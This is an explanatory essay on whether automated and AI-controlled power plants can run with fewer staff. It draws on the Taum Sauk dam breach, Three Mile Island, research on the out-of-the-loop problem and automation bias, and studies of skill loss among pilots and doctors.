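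Without a crew on site, nobody could repair the jammed valve in time. A remote operator could still trip the unit after about nine minutes, and the protection system should trip it at 15 minutes if the operator hasn't. The unstaffed plant can therefore stop safely, but it can't keep generating through this fault.

The fan fault allows more time, but the unstaffed site still has only 20 of the 360 minutes to spare. A missed phone call or an icy road would use that up, so the takeover is feasible but hardly reliable. Leaving the site unstaffed adds 120 minutes before anyone knows about the fault and 55 minutes of travel, so detection accounts for more of the difference than travel does.

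Both delays could be shortened without a permanent crew. If the remote centre sends a technician as soon as the alarm sounds, the hour of travel overlaps with the hour of diagnosis and decision, and the total falls to 280 minutes. An independent sensor that raised the alarm after one hour would cut the total to 220 minutes, even without early dispatch. Neither change would save the unit with the jammed valve, which would need a remote-controlled bypass valve.

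### Limits on credit for fast action

Designers of a nuclear plant must show that it would stay safe in a set of assumed accidents. If their analysis relies on an operator acting in time, they are taking "credit" for that action. Regulators restrict this credit most tightly early in an accident, when operators have had little time to work out what is happening.

*Early initiation of safety systems*, from the UK's nuclear regulator (ONR), advises inspectors that safety systems should keep a facility within its safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator to start, adjust or disable them. Operators may act during that time, but the safety case should not depend on it. Under this guidance, the jammed valve would need an automatic remedy even at a fully staffed site, because 15 minutes is too short to rely on an operator.

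The United States has a standard for the same purpose, ANSI/ANS-58.8. According to GlobalSpec, engineers use it to work out the minimum response times for operator actions after an automatic reactor trip, and to help decide which actions a person may perform and which must be automatic.

The limits on credit for operator action have to cover slow crews and accidents that are hard to recognise, so they can look too cautious beside calculations for particular accidents. One NRC report used a computer model of a two-loop pressurised water reactor to find the latest moment at which operators could act and still meet the safety criteria. The cases included a loss of normal feedwater, in which operators had to start the backup supply by hand. They had more time than they needed. Spare time in a few known accidents is not a strong reason to relax the limits.

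NRC guidance calls for a human-factors review when a plant modification changes what staff must do, or how quickly they must do it, in a way that could affect safety. The guidance gives the example of replacing an automatic action with a manual one. Making an operator the backup for an AI controller also adds a manual action, which the plant's owner could test in the same way before relying on it.

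A designer can also make the time available longer. Passive cooling removes heat by gravity, natural circulation or evaporation, without powered pumps. It starts with little or no help from operators, and a large store of water then absorbs the heat while people work out what to do. The time until a tank boils dry is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{mL}{Q}$$

where *m* is the mass of water, *L* is the heat needed to boil away a kilogram of it (about 2.26 MJ), and *Q* is the rate at which the reactor gives off heat. For illustration, 1,000 tonnes of water absorbing 40 MW would last nearly 16 hours. It would really last longer, because a reactor's leftover heat falls steadily after shutdown. Twice as much water would double the time.

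Some passive cooling systems need a valve to open first, and someone eventually has to refill the tank. Passive cooling also protects the fuel but does not maintain the power supply, so a plant that can safely wait 16 hours for an engineer may be shut down for all of that time.

### Taum Sauk

Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage hydroelectric plant in Missouri. It pumped water to a mountaintop reservoir, mostly at night, and released it through turbines when demand was high. The reservoir had no spillway, so its control system was the only safeguard against overfilling. Operators ran the pumps from another plant about 120 miles away, and nobody was at Taum Sauk overnight.

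In late 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to stop leaks and replaced its level instruments. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an independent report for the federal regulator FERC, explains how the new instruments failed. Three pressure sensors sat deep in the reservoir inside plastic pipes, and the controls averaged their readings. Because anchor bolts would have pierced the new liner, the installers attached the pipes to cables fixed only at the top and bottom. The flow from the pumps worked the pipes loose and bent them, which pulled the sensors upwards. A sensor nearer the surface measures less pressure, so the controls showed less water than there was.

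Two backup probes near the top of the wall were originally set up to stop the pumps if water touched either one. To prevent false trips, an engineer added a one-minute delay and later changed the logic so that both probes had to be wet. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) concludes that requiring both probes removed a layer of redundancy.

Someone had also moved the probes higher, and investigators could not establish when or why. The upper probe was now just below the top of the wall beside it. But the dam had settled unevenly, and 33 other wall sections were lower than that probe, so water would pour over them before the backup could act.

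The staff had warnings that the water was too high. On 25 September 2005, workers saw water going over the wall in high winds. Two days later, the plant superintendent found the water four inches from the top at one point, although the controls showed a normal level. Staff excluded from the average one sensor that disagreed with the other two, and added 0.4 feet to the reading. In early October they found the bent pipes, realized that the readings were too low, and lowered the shutdown level by two feet. They planned a repair and had the materials by late November, but had trouble scheduling the work. Meanwhile the pipes could still move, so a fixed correction could not account for a changing error.

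On the night of 13 December, with both pumps running, the displayed water level stayed flat for about 12 minutes when it should have risen about two feet. Hendron and colleagues think the sensors were rising as fast as the water. An operator stopped the last pump at 5:15 the next morning, just before the automatic shutdown point.

| Water level or equipment height | Feet above sea level |
|---|---|
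| Level on the operator's screen at 5:15 | 1,593.7 |
| Automatic shutdown of the last pump | 1,594.0 |
| Lowest section of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Estimated true water level | about 1,597.4 to 1,597.7 |
| Upper backup probe | 1,597.7 |

The dam gave way at about the moment the pump stopped. Over a billion gallons of water ran down the mountain, and the reservoir emptied within about 25 minutes. According to a later FERC order (2006), the flood destroyed a house in a state park and injured the five people who lived there, three of them children.

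Two former employees testified that their computers showed nothing unusual while water was running over the wall (St. Louis Public Radio, *Ameren workers say computers showed nothing unusual at Taum Sauk*, 2007). After the breach, the displayed level did change, dropping about 12 feet by 5:20 with no unit running. The remote operator logged abnormal readings at 5:38 and called the superintendent at 5:40. At 5:41, the county's emergency dispatcher received a call about water on a highway.

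### Would someone on site have stopped it?

AmerenUE's chief executive, Thomas Voss, thought a worker on site probably could not have prevented the Taum Sauk reservoir's collapse. In St. Louis Public Radio's *Concerns were raised about Taum Sauk staffing 40 years before collapse* (2007), he argued that nobody could see the whole reservoir at once or reach a switch fast enough, because the failure took only about ten minutes. Voss had an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing supports him. Hendron and colleagues estimate that water reached the lowest part of the wall at about 5:07, roughly eight minutes before the breach. In that time, a lone worker would have had to find the overflow in the dark, somewhere along 6,562 feet of wall, and then get the pump stopped.

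But the fault had begun weeks earlier. The staff had 11 weeks to act after the superintendent's discovery on 27 September. They could have shown that the error was growing by comparing the water level with the wall after each filling, and Hendron and colleagues list the near-absence of such checks among the main causes. A pressure gauge in the powerhouse also provided a rough check on the reservoir sensors when the pumps were idle. On the morning before the breach, it showed a level 4.2 feet higher than the sensors did.

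More staff would not have been enough unless the plant also responded more firmly to the problems they found. People at Taum Sauk had already seen the overflow and the bent pipes, but the plant kept pumping. Ameren, the parent company, later promised to check whether all its employees understood the signs of possible plant failure. That was worth doing, but the Taum Sauk staff had recognised the sensor problem and relied on a temporary correction for two months.

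The staffing dispute dated back to the plant's opening in 1963. A union wanted operators there around the clock, at a cost of about $80,000 a year, but state regulators sided with the company. One commissioner, William Barton, dissented and would have required overnight staff at least until experience showed that the plant could run automatically without danger to the public. By 2005 the plant had been operating for 42 years, which might well have satisfied him. But its level instruments were only a year old, and the panel judged them inferior to every earlier system at the site. A plant's good safety record is weak evidence that replacement equipment is safe, and the same applies to an AI controller after a major update.

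### What carries over to AI

Taum Sauk used ordinary automation, not an AI controller. Its equipment followed rules that engineers had written, using a false measurement. The disaster therefore does not show how often learned models fail, and it did not involve confident wrong advice or conditions unlike those a model was trained on.

An AI controller that relied on those three sensors would have received the same false level. It might even have used the reservoir more aggressively, because an optimiser tends to run right up to its limit, and a one-foot margin doesn't protect against an error of several feet. The backup problem would also apply to an AI-controlled plant. An owner can't assume a protection system is independent of the AI just because it has its own sensors. Someone has to check that it will act before the damage starts, and check again after every change.

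A failure would be harder to investigate if an AI system had been in control. At Taum Sauk, engineers could read the control program and find the exact changes to the backup logic. They also found a programming error from September 2005 that had disconnected the probes from one of the two pumps, but it did not contribute to the breach. A learned model usually has no single line of code that explains a bad decision, so investigators would need saved copies of the model and its inputs to reproduce what it did.

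AI might also have helped. A model that predicted the water level from the pumps' operation could have flagged those 12 minutes of flat readings almost six hours before the dam broke. A simple rule could have done the same, since two pumps at that level raised the water by about ten feet an hour. Either would have given the remote operators time to stop pumping and send someone to look at the wall.

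## Whether a supervisor notices and understands a failure

At Taum Sauk, the displayed water level stayed flat for 12 minutes while both pumps were running, and nobody acted on it. Researchers call this kind of lapse the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who supervise an automatic system tend to notice trouble later and handle it less well than people who control the process themselves. There are strong reasons to expect this problem, and laboratory experiments give it moderate support, but the few experiments with professional nuclear crews have mostly not found it.

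### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. It describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to log readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

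An attentive operator still can't check most of the computer's decisions. The owner installed the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster. An operator can see that a steam setpoint of 518 °C is within limits, but can't repeat the search that produced it. Bainbridge concludes that the operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, and calls the task of monitoring the computer impossible.

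Taking over is also hard. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of it, made up of recent decisions and predictions about what will happen next. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who takes over after an alarm has no such preparation. The fault will probably also require unusual actions, so the supervisor needs more skill than normal, after long periods with little practice.

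Working out what the plant is doing can cause a long delay. In the earlier example of the jammed feedwater valve, a crew on site needed 12 of the 15 minutes available, including four for diagnosis. If diagnosis took 15 minutes instead of four, the crew would need 23 minutes in total and finish eight minutes too late.

Bainbridge sums this up as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the plant could do. A very reliable system may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely have to intervene.

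Bainbridge reasons carefully from earlier studies, but some steps in the argument are stronger than others. The half-hour limit is one of the weaker steps because it comes from dull visual tasks, whereas control-room operators also talk, answer alarms and move between screens. The claim that a person needs time to understand a plant is harder to dispute. Bainbridge also accepts that a plant can shut down automatically where shutdown is simple and cheap, so the paradox matters most when people have to keep a plant running through a fault.

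### Why people defer to the machine

An operator who notices something odd may still trust the computer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automatic system's output even when it is wrong. It leads some operators to follow a bad recommendation and others to do nothing because the system has raised no alert.

The bias toward deferring to the AI is hard to train away because deferring is often sensible. Suppose an AI controller is right in 99 percent of yes-or-no decisions and an operator in 90 percent, and that their errors are independent. In 10,000 decisions, only the AI would be right 990 times, and only the operator would be right 90 times. The AI would therefore be right in about 92 percent of their disagreements. An operator who wanted to be right as often as possible would always defer, and so would catch none of the AI's 100 errors.

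Giving operators a measurement that the AI doesn't use helps much more than telling them to be more sceptical. If the operator could consult a separate gauge that was right 99.9 percent of the time, the gauge would be right in about 91 percent of its disagreements with the AI.

### What the laboratory experiments found

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes an experiment in which participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. The experiment compared several ways of dividing control between person and machine before the failure.

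Participants with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. Psychologists call this grasp situation awareness: knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Intermediate levels of automation preserved it better than full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the decline was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers. If so, an operator who watches the screen constantly can still lose situation awareness.

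Other researchers then varied the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does and whether it only gathers information or also chooses and carries out actions. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such studies, led by Onnasch. The meta-analysis found that more automation improved routine work but made performance worse when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

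The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where *C* counts the pairs of conditions in which the more automated one scored higher, and *D* counts the pairs in which it scored lower. A value of 1 means that every step up in automation raised the score, and −1 means that every step lowered it.

| Measure | Average tau | One-tailed *p* |
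|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit in the first row is much better established than the harms. The *p* values come from one-tailed tests, which detect changes only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, neither the loss of awareness nor the poorer response to failure would reach the usual 5 percent threshold. The studies behind the average for awareness also disagreed considerably. Of the 11, five found that awareness fell as automation increased, four found no trend, and two found that it rose. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a simulated control task.

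Tau also measures only order, not size, so a one-second delay counts as much as a one-minute delay. An owner therefore can't use these results in the takeover condition to calculate how many minutes of delay automation would add.

The most useful finding for plant owners is that the harm seemed most likely once the automation moved from helping people analyse information to choosing an action for them. An AI that recommends a new setpoint is choosing an action, even in advisory mode, where a person still makes the change, so it is riskier than an AI that only flags an odd bearing temperature. Keeping a human in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee that the human keeps thinking about the plant.

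### Licensed crews in nuclear simulators

Most of the pooled studies used simple tasks, and few used professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. Eight crews of three tested a pressure relief system using software that presented the procedure, with a manual version and three increasing degrees of automation. In each scenario, a valve failed to close.

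The crews dealt with the valve no worse when they had more automation, and their workload did not change. Their measured situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would fall.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), reviews this 2002 experiment and three others from nuclear simulators. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. None of the operators was used to automation that ran the whole plant. Researchers searched the performance data for signs that a crew had lost track, and found 17 probable cases for experts to examine. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

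In another experiment, on a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming the response to failures. This is weaker evidence because most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. They also worked alone and did not have to use the software.

A fourth experiment, from 1998, raised doubts about the concept of levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to calculate how automated each of six realistic scenarios was, using records of controllers, protection systems and manual actions. Almost any ranking of the scenarios was possible, depending on the formula. In a real plant, the amount of automation changes with the task, so researchers can't easily vary one while holding the other constant. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning also question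 whether the existing data are suitable for design decisions in complex workplaces.

### Why the results differ

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment with licensed crews had not tested their prediction, because the valve failed while the procedure software kept working. In a proper test, the software would have suggested a wrong step or left out something important. It is not surprising that correctly working software for managing faults does not make people worse at managing them.

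This seems the best explanation of the difference, but the experiment is still relevant. Stuck valves are far more common than tests of a control system with deliberately bad advice, and an owner wants to know whether automation keeps a crew from noticing such faults. The experiment gives some reassurance about that, but very little about a crew whose AI controller is confidently wrong.

The two sides also disagree about how to measure awareness. The Halden researchers in Norway, who ran the experiment, asked operators which plant measurements were important. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the questionnaire had detected differences between scenarios in other simulator experiments. This shows that the questionnaire measures something, but probably not whether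 operators knew the plant's current state when the fault began.

The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect better. They reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, and this trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning gave it little weight because measured performance hadn't changed, but Wickens and colleagues thought it deserved more. Experienced operators may well sense that they are losing track of the plant before their performance drops in a short test, though they may also just dislike a new way of working.

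Eight crews are also too few to rule out a serious problem. If all eight noticed a fault, the true proportion of crews that would miss it could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31$$

at 95 percent confidence. Licensed operators are scarce, so larger trials are difficult. The NRC now also collects data from formerly licensed operators, which might help.

Repeated faults may also have made the test easier. People often miss the first failure of a reliable system and then watch more closely. After one stuck valve, a simulator crew has good reason to expect another. The crews also worked in teams of three on a single procedure, whereas someone at a remote operations centre may be watching several plants.

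In an older experiment, Metzger and Parasuraman gave 20 experienced air traffic controllers software that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths but sometimes made mistakes. The controllers did better with the software when it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, but the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.14). With only 20 participants, it is defensible either to count this as no effect, as Jamieson and Skraaning do in their slides, or to point to the trend, as supporters of the lumberjack effect do.

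Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), and Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open. An owner can't safely assume that professional crews will lose track of an automated plant, or that they won't. The owner would learn more from a trial on its own simulator than from either body of research, provided the AI gives wrong advice at least once, without warning, after a long run of good advice.

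### AI advisers and agents

Newer AI systems give people more to supervise. An AI agent, usually built around a language model, carries out a task in many steps that it chooses itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising such agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Users face a stream of permission requests and stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. An optimiser that asked for 36 approvals an hour, as in the earlier example, would probably have the same effect.

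Much of the evidence on whether supervisors notice an AI's failures comes from software developers. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers took a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An operator might similarly read an agent's plan for starting a turbine, find it sensible, and not check whether the valves had moved accordingly. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, few of them about industrial control, and plant operators have alarms and independent instruments that programmers lack. The paper's warning about asking one person to approve hundreds of similar requests still applies well to plants, because the problem comes from the repetition.

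Researchers are trying to put limits on the advice AI gives in nuclear control rooms. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. A learned model identifies the initial fault from 33 plant measurements. Other software finds the matching procedure, simulates how an operator would think through it, and estimates the chance of human error. If the overall risk is too high, a "safety gate" blocks automatic action and requires a person's approval.

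Xiao and colleagues report that the system anticipated problems caused by the control-room screens and restricted unsafe recommendations. But the design has two weaknesses. A wrong automatic diagnosis would misdirect every later step, although Xiao and colleagues say that automation eliminates the errors people make when diagnosing faults by hand. The risk score also includes the estimated chance of human error, so the gate may require a person's judgement when that estimate is highest.

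### Three Mile Island

During the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, operators at the plant's second reactor cut back an emergency cooling system that had started correctly. The accident is the best-known counterexample to the assumption, made in most plans for human oversight, that a plant is safer when people can step in.

Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the turbine and reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and opened a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. About two minutes later, emergency pumps automatically began replacing the lost water.

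The relief valve's indicator light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators believed the valve was shut. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, which normally rises and falls with the amount of water in the system. Because the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, water surged up into it while the system was losing water.

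The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. Less than three minutes after the emergency pumps started, they shut one down and sharply reduced the flow from the other. The leak continued until about 6:20, when a supervisor arriving for the next shift had a second valve closed to block it. Around half of the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and people nearby received only small doses.

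A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling running early on. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators were alert and working hard, but on the wrong problem. Bainbridge's point that operators need an up-to-date mental picture of the plant explains the accident better than the half-hour limit on attention does.

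The Three Mile Island accident also fits a later extension of Bainbridge's idea. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the word "irony" to any solution that makes a problem worse, and discusses training and procedures as well as automation. At Three Mile Island, trained operators followed a rule that made sense in normal operation but led them to do the wrong thing during an unfamiliar leak. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake in 1977, at low power and without damaging the reactor, but the Three Mile Island crew never learned the lesson from it.

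People should still be able to override automatic systems, since a person eventually stopped the leak and the automatic systems did not. But the right to override needs conditions. After the accident, US plants adopted rules that told operators to keep emergency cooling running until measurements showed that the water was safely below its boiling point. An owner could apply the same principle to an AI-controlled plant by letting operators switch off the AI at any time but requiring specific evidence before they cut back a protection system.

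### Displays, alarms and explanations

The simplest improvement is to measure what operators need to know. At Three Mile Island, a light showed only the command sent to the relief valve, so US regulators afterwards required a direct indication of relief-valve position. The crew at Pareh-Sar similarly found its leaking spray valve by comparing the commanded flow with the measured flow.

Operators also need to see what the automation is doing to keep readings normal. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Suppose steam needs 5 kg/s of cooling spray and a leaking valve lets through an extra 1 kg/s. The control loop commands 4 kg/s, and the temperature stays normal. The leak affects the temperature only when the plant needs less than 1 kg/s of spray, because the loop can't command less than zero. A display that compares the command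 with its usual value, or an alarm on the difference, would reveal the leak much earlier.

Bainbridge recommends software that analyses alarms and helps operators find the right part of the plant, because a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Screens that show only what operators need during normal operation can hide the start of an abnormal event. Bainbridge favours a separate, directly wired display for the most important measurements, which would also help if the AI or its screens failed. Bainbridge did not test these recommendations in an experiment.

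Transparent automation displays its goal, the reasons for its actions and its prediction of what will happen next. Reviews of experiments have found that this can improve situation awareness and help people recover when the automation fails. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) also reports benefits of transparency in an experiment with an imperfect air traffic control aid. Much of this evidence comes from simulated vehicles and aircraft, so the size of the benefit in a power plant is uncertain.

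Some explanations are also easier to use than others. An operator can check the temperature limit that held the optimiser to 518 °C in the earlier example. A language model's account of its reasoning is harder to use because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, it may not reflect what led to the answer. They also cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

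People are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own, according to Mitchell and colleagues. For a few important decisions, such as whether to continue a start-up after an odd reading, operators could enter their own judgement before the screen shows the AI's. That would take perhaps a minute each time, which is practical a few times a shift but not 36 times an hour.

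## How the ability to run a plant by hand is lost and kept

Operators who have to form a judgement before seeing the AI's answer also get some practice at judging. At a highly automated plant, that may be most of the practice they get. Running a plant by hand takes at least three abilities, which probably fade at different rates, so how much this practice matters depends on which ability is involved.

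Hand control is the skill of bringing a process to its target without overshooting. For example, when an operator adds cooling spray by hand, the steam temperature takes a while to fall. A beginner tends to add more water in the meantime and then has to cut back. Operators learn this skill by repetition, because they can see their mistakes in how the process responds.

Diagnosis means working out from the readings what has gone wrong. Operators learn it by meeting many different faults, preferably beside someone who can explain them. A well-run plant has few faults, so even without AI its operators get little practice.

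Operators also need to know the quirks of their own plant, such as which gauge reads high and which valve sticks in cold weather. They learn these over years of walking round the equipment, and often nobody writes them down. This knowledge fades from memory and also goes out of date. After a year away, an operator may perfectly remember a pump that the plant has since replaced.

### How fast unused skills fade

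Psychologists usually measure skill loss as an effect size:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{later}} - M_{\text{trained}}}{s}$$

$M_{\text{trained}}$ is the average score just after training, $M_{\text{later}}$ is the average after a period without practice, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary between people. A negative *d* means people have lost skill.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles. The average loss of skill was 1.15 standard deviations for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 for physical ones. This suggests that operators lose the ability to diagnose faults faster than the ability to work the controls by hand.

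One paper estimates that performance falls by about 1.4 standard deviations (*d* = −1.4) after more than a year without practice. It describes this as performing at less than 92 percent of the earlier level, but that misreads the statistic. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person now does worse than about 92 percent of people did just after training.

A plant owner can't use these averages to decide how often operators should practise. About 88 percent of the data came from laboratories. Half of the results covered gaps of a week or less, and only three covered more than a year. The average loss was also larger after one to seven days (1.01 standard deviations) than after one to three months (0.65), presumably because the studies used different tasks.

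A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Operators who are out of practice may therefore still act promptly but make more mistakes.

Skills learned for work may last longer. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 35 manuscripts, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear link between the loss and the time without practice. Unlike most people in these studies, plant operators rarely stop practicing completely. They keep watching the process and do some of the work, which may preserve part of the skill.

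There is less evidence from industrial plants. Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) wrote that skill at following procedures can decay significantly within a few weeks, and listed chemical operators among the groups in which this had been seen. A chemical operator's work is fairly close to a power plant operator's, but the remark gives no rate of loss for either job. The nuclear simulator experiments described earlier don't give one either, because they did not follow crews through years of little manual work.

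### Airline pilots

Pilots are a better comparison than people who have stopped practising, because they keep working while automation does much of the job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Eleven at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

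The pilots' hand-flying skills had lasted fairly well. They sometimes strayed from the assigned speed or altitude, but made few serious errors. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune the older radio equipment. Their more serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were or decide what had to happen next.

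The researchers also disabled the automatic warnings and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty reading away from their assigned altitude. Those 12 included all five who hadn't checked the other altimeters. The seven pilots who at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others in any of the failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

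The study didn't measure the pilots' skills before they used automation, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. The copilot in the simulator was also told not to point out problems, whereas a control-room operator can usually ask a colleague. The error rates therefore don't apply to power plants. But the pilots kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that go with them, which matches what Arthur and colleagues found in very different tasks. The same pattern probably holds for plant operators.

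Casner and colleagues think that steering by hand while following the flight director probably isn't enough to maintain a pilot's skill at scanning instruments. A plant operator in advisory mode, who types in setpoints recommended by an AI, is in much the same position and gets no practice in choosing them.

### Doctors who used AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

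The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. That is a drop of six percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

AI may not have caused all of that drop. The centres did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Even with the AI switched on, doctors at the centres found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, which is below the rate before the AI arrived. That difference could be chance, but a loss of unaided skill would not explain it.

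A Norwegian trial of AI in colonoscopy found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

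The two results can both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time the researchers retested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to forget how to recognise a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

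Power plants resemble the Polish centres more, because their operators would use the AI on most shifts and occasionally have to work without it. But searching a camera image is more like spotting an odd reading than controlling a boiler by hand, so neither study is much evidence about hand control. If the Polish drop is real and comes from habit, a plant could probably reverse a similar drop with regular shifts without AI, long before anyone needed retraining.

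### Training the next generation

The pilots and the experienced doctors had all learned their work before it was automated. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots get less initial training in flying by hand. New plant operators could also get less initial training by hand, because they learn on the routine work that AI controllers take over, such as adjusting output and starting the plant.

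Suppose a gas plant starts up 60 times a year and five crews share the starts equally. A new operator takes part in 12 a year, or 48 over four years. If an automatic sequence handles all but ten of the plant's starts each year, the new operator takes part in only two manual starts a year, or eight over four years. The plant may run better as a result, and nobody will notice the operators' lack of practice until an automatic start fails.

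Working with an AI doesn't necessarily teach people the job either. In the Norwegian trial, seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent after it was removed. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the start and the end. Some of these doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

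Meanwhile, the people who could teach newcomers are leaving. According to a widely repeated forecast, about 40 percent of plant operators will retire by 2030. The forecast dates back to at least March 2026, when Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric, which sells industrial automation, gave it at the CERAWeek energy conference. Power Magazine's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes* reports his remark without a source for the figure.

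Wafi's figure may originally have measured something else. In *Automation and digitisation key to closing the industrial skills gap*, Le Sant, Schneider Electric's technology chief for industrial automation, discusses a 2024 report by the company and the research firm Omdia. He writes that people aged 55 and over make up 25 to 40 percent of workforces in Japan, Europe and the US. There is no proof that Wafi's figure came from there, and many people of 55 will still be working in 2030. In *Operator Training Simulators*, Vermeulen (2025), who also works for Schneider Electric, writes that most baby boomers will have retired by 2035.

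US government figures give a similar number, but it measures job openings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 3,400 openings a year among 43,700 plant operators, distributors and dispatchers, all to replace people who leave. Over five years, that is 17,000 openings, equal to 39 percent of the jobs. O*NET's *National Employment Trends*, which uses slightly older projections, implies almost the same share for non-nuclear plant operators alone. These openings include those left by people who change occupation, and the same job can fall vacant twice.

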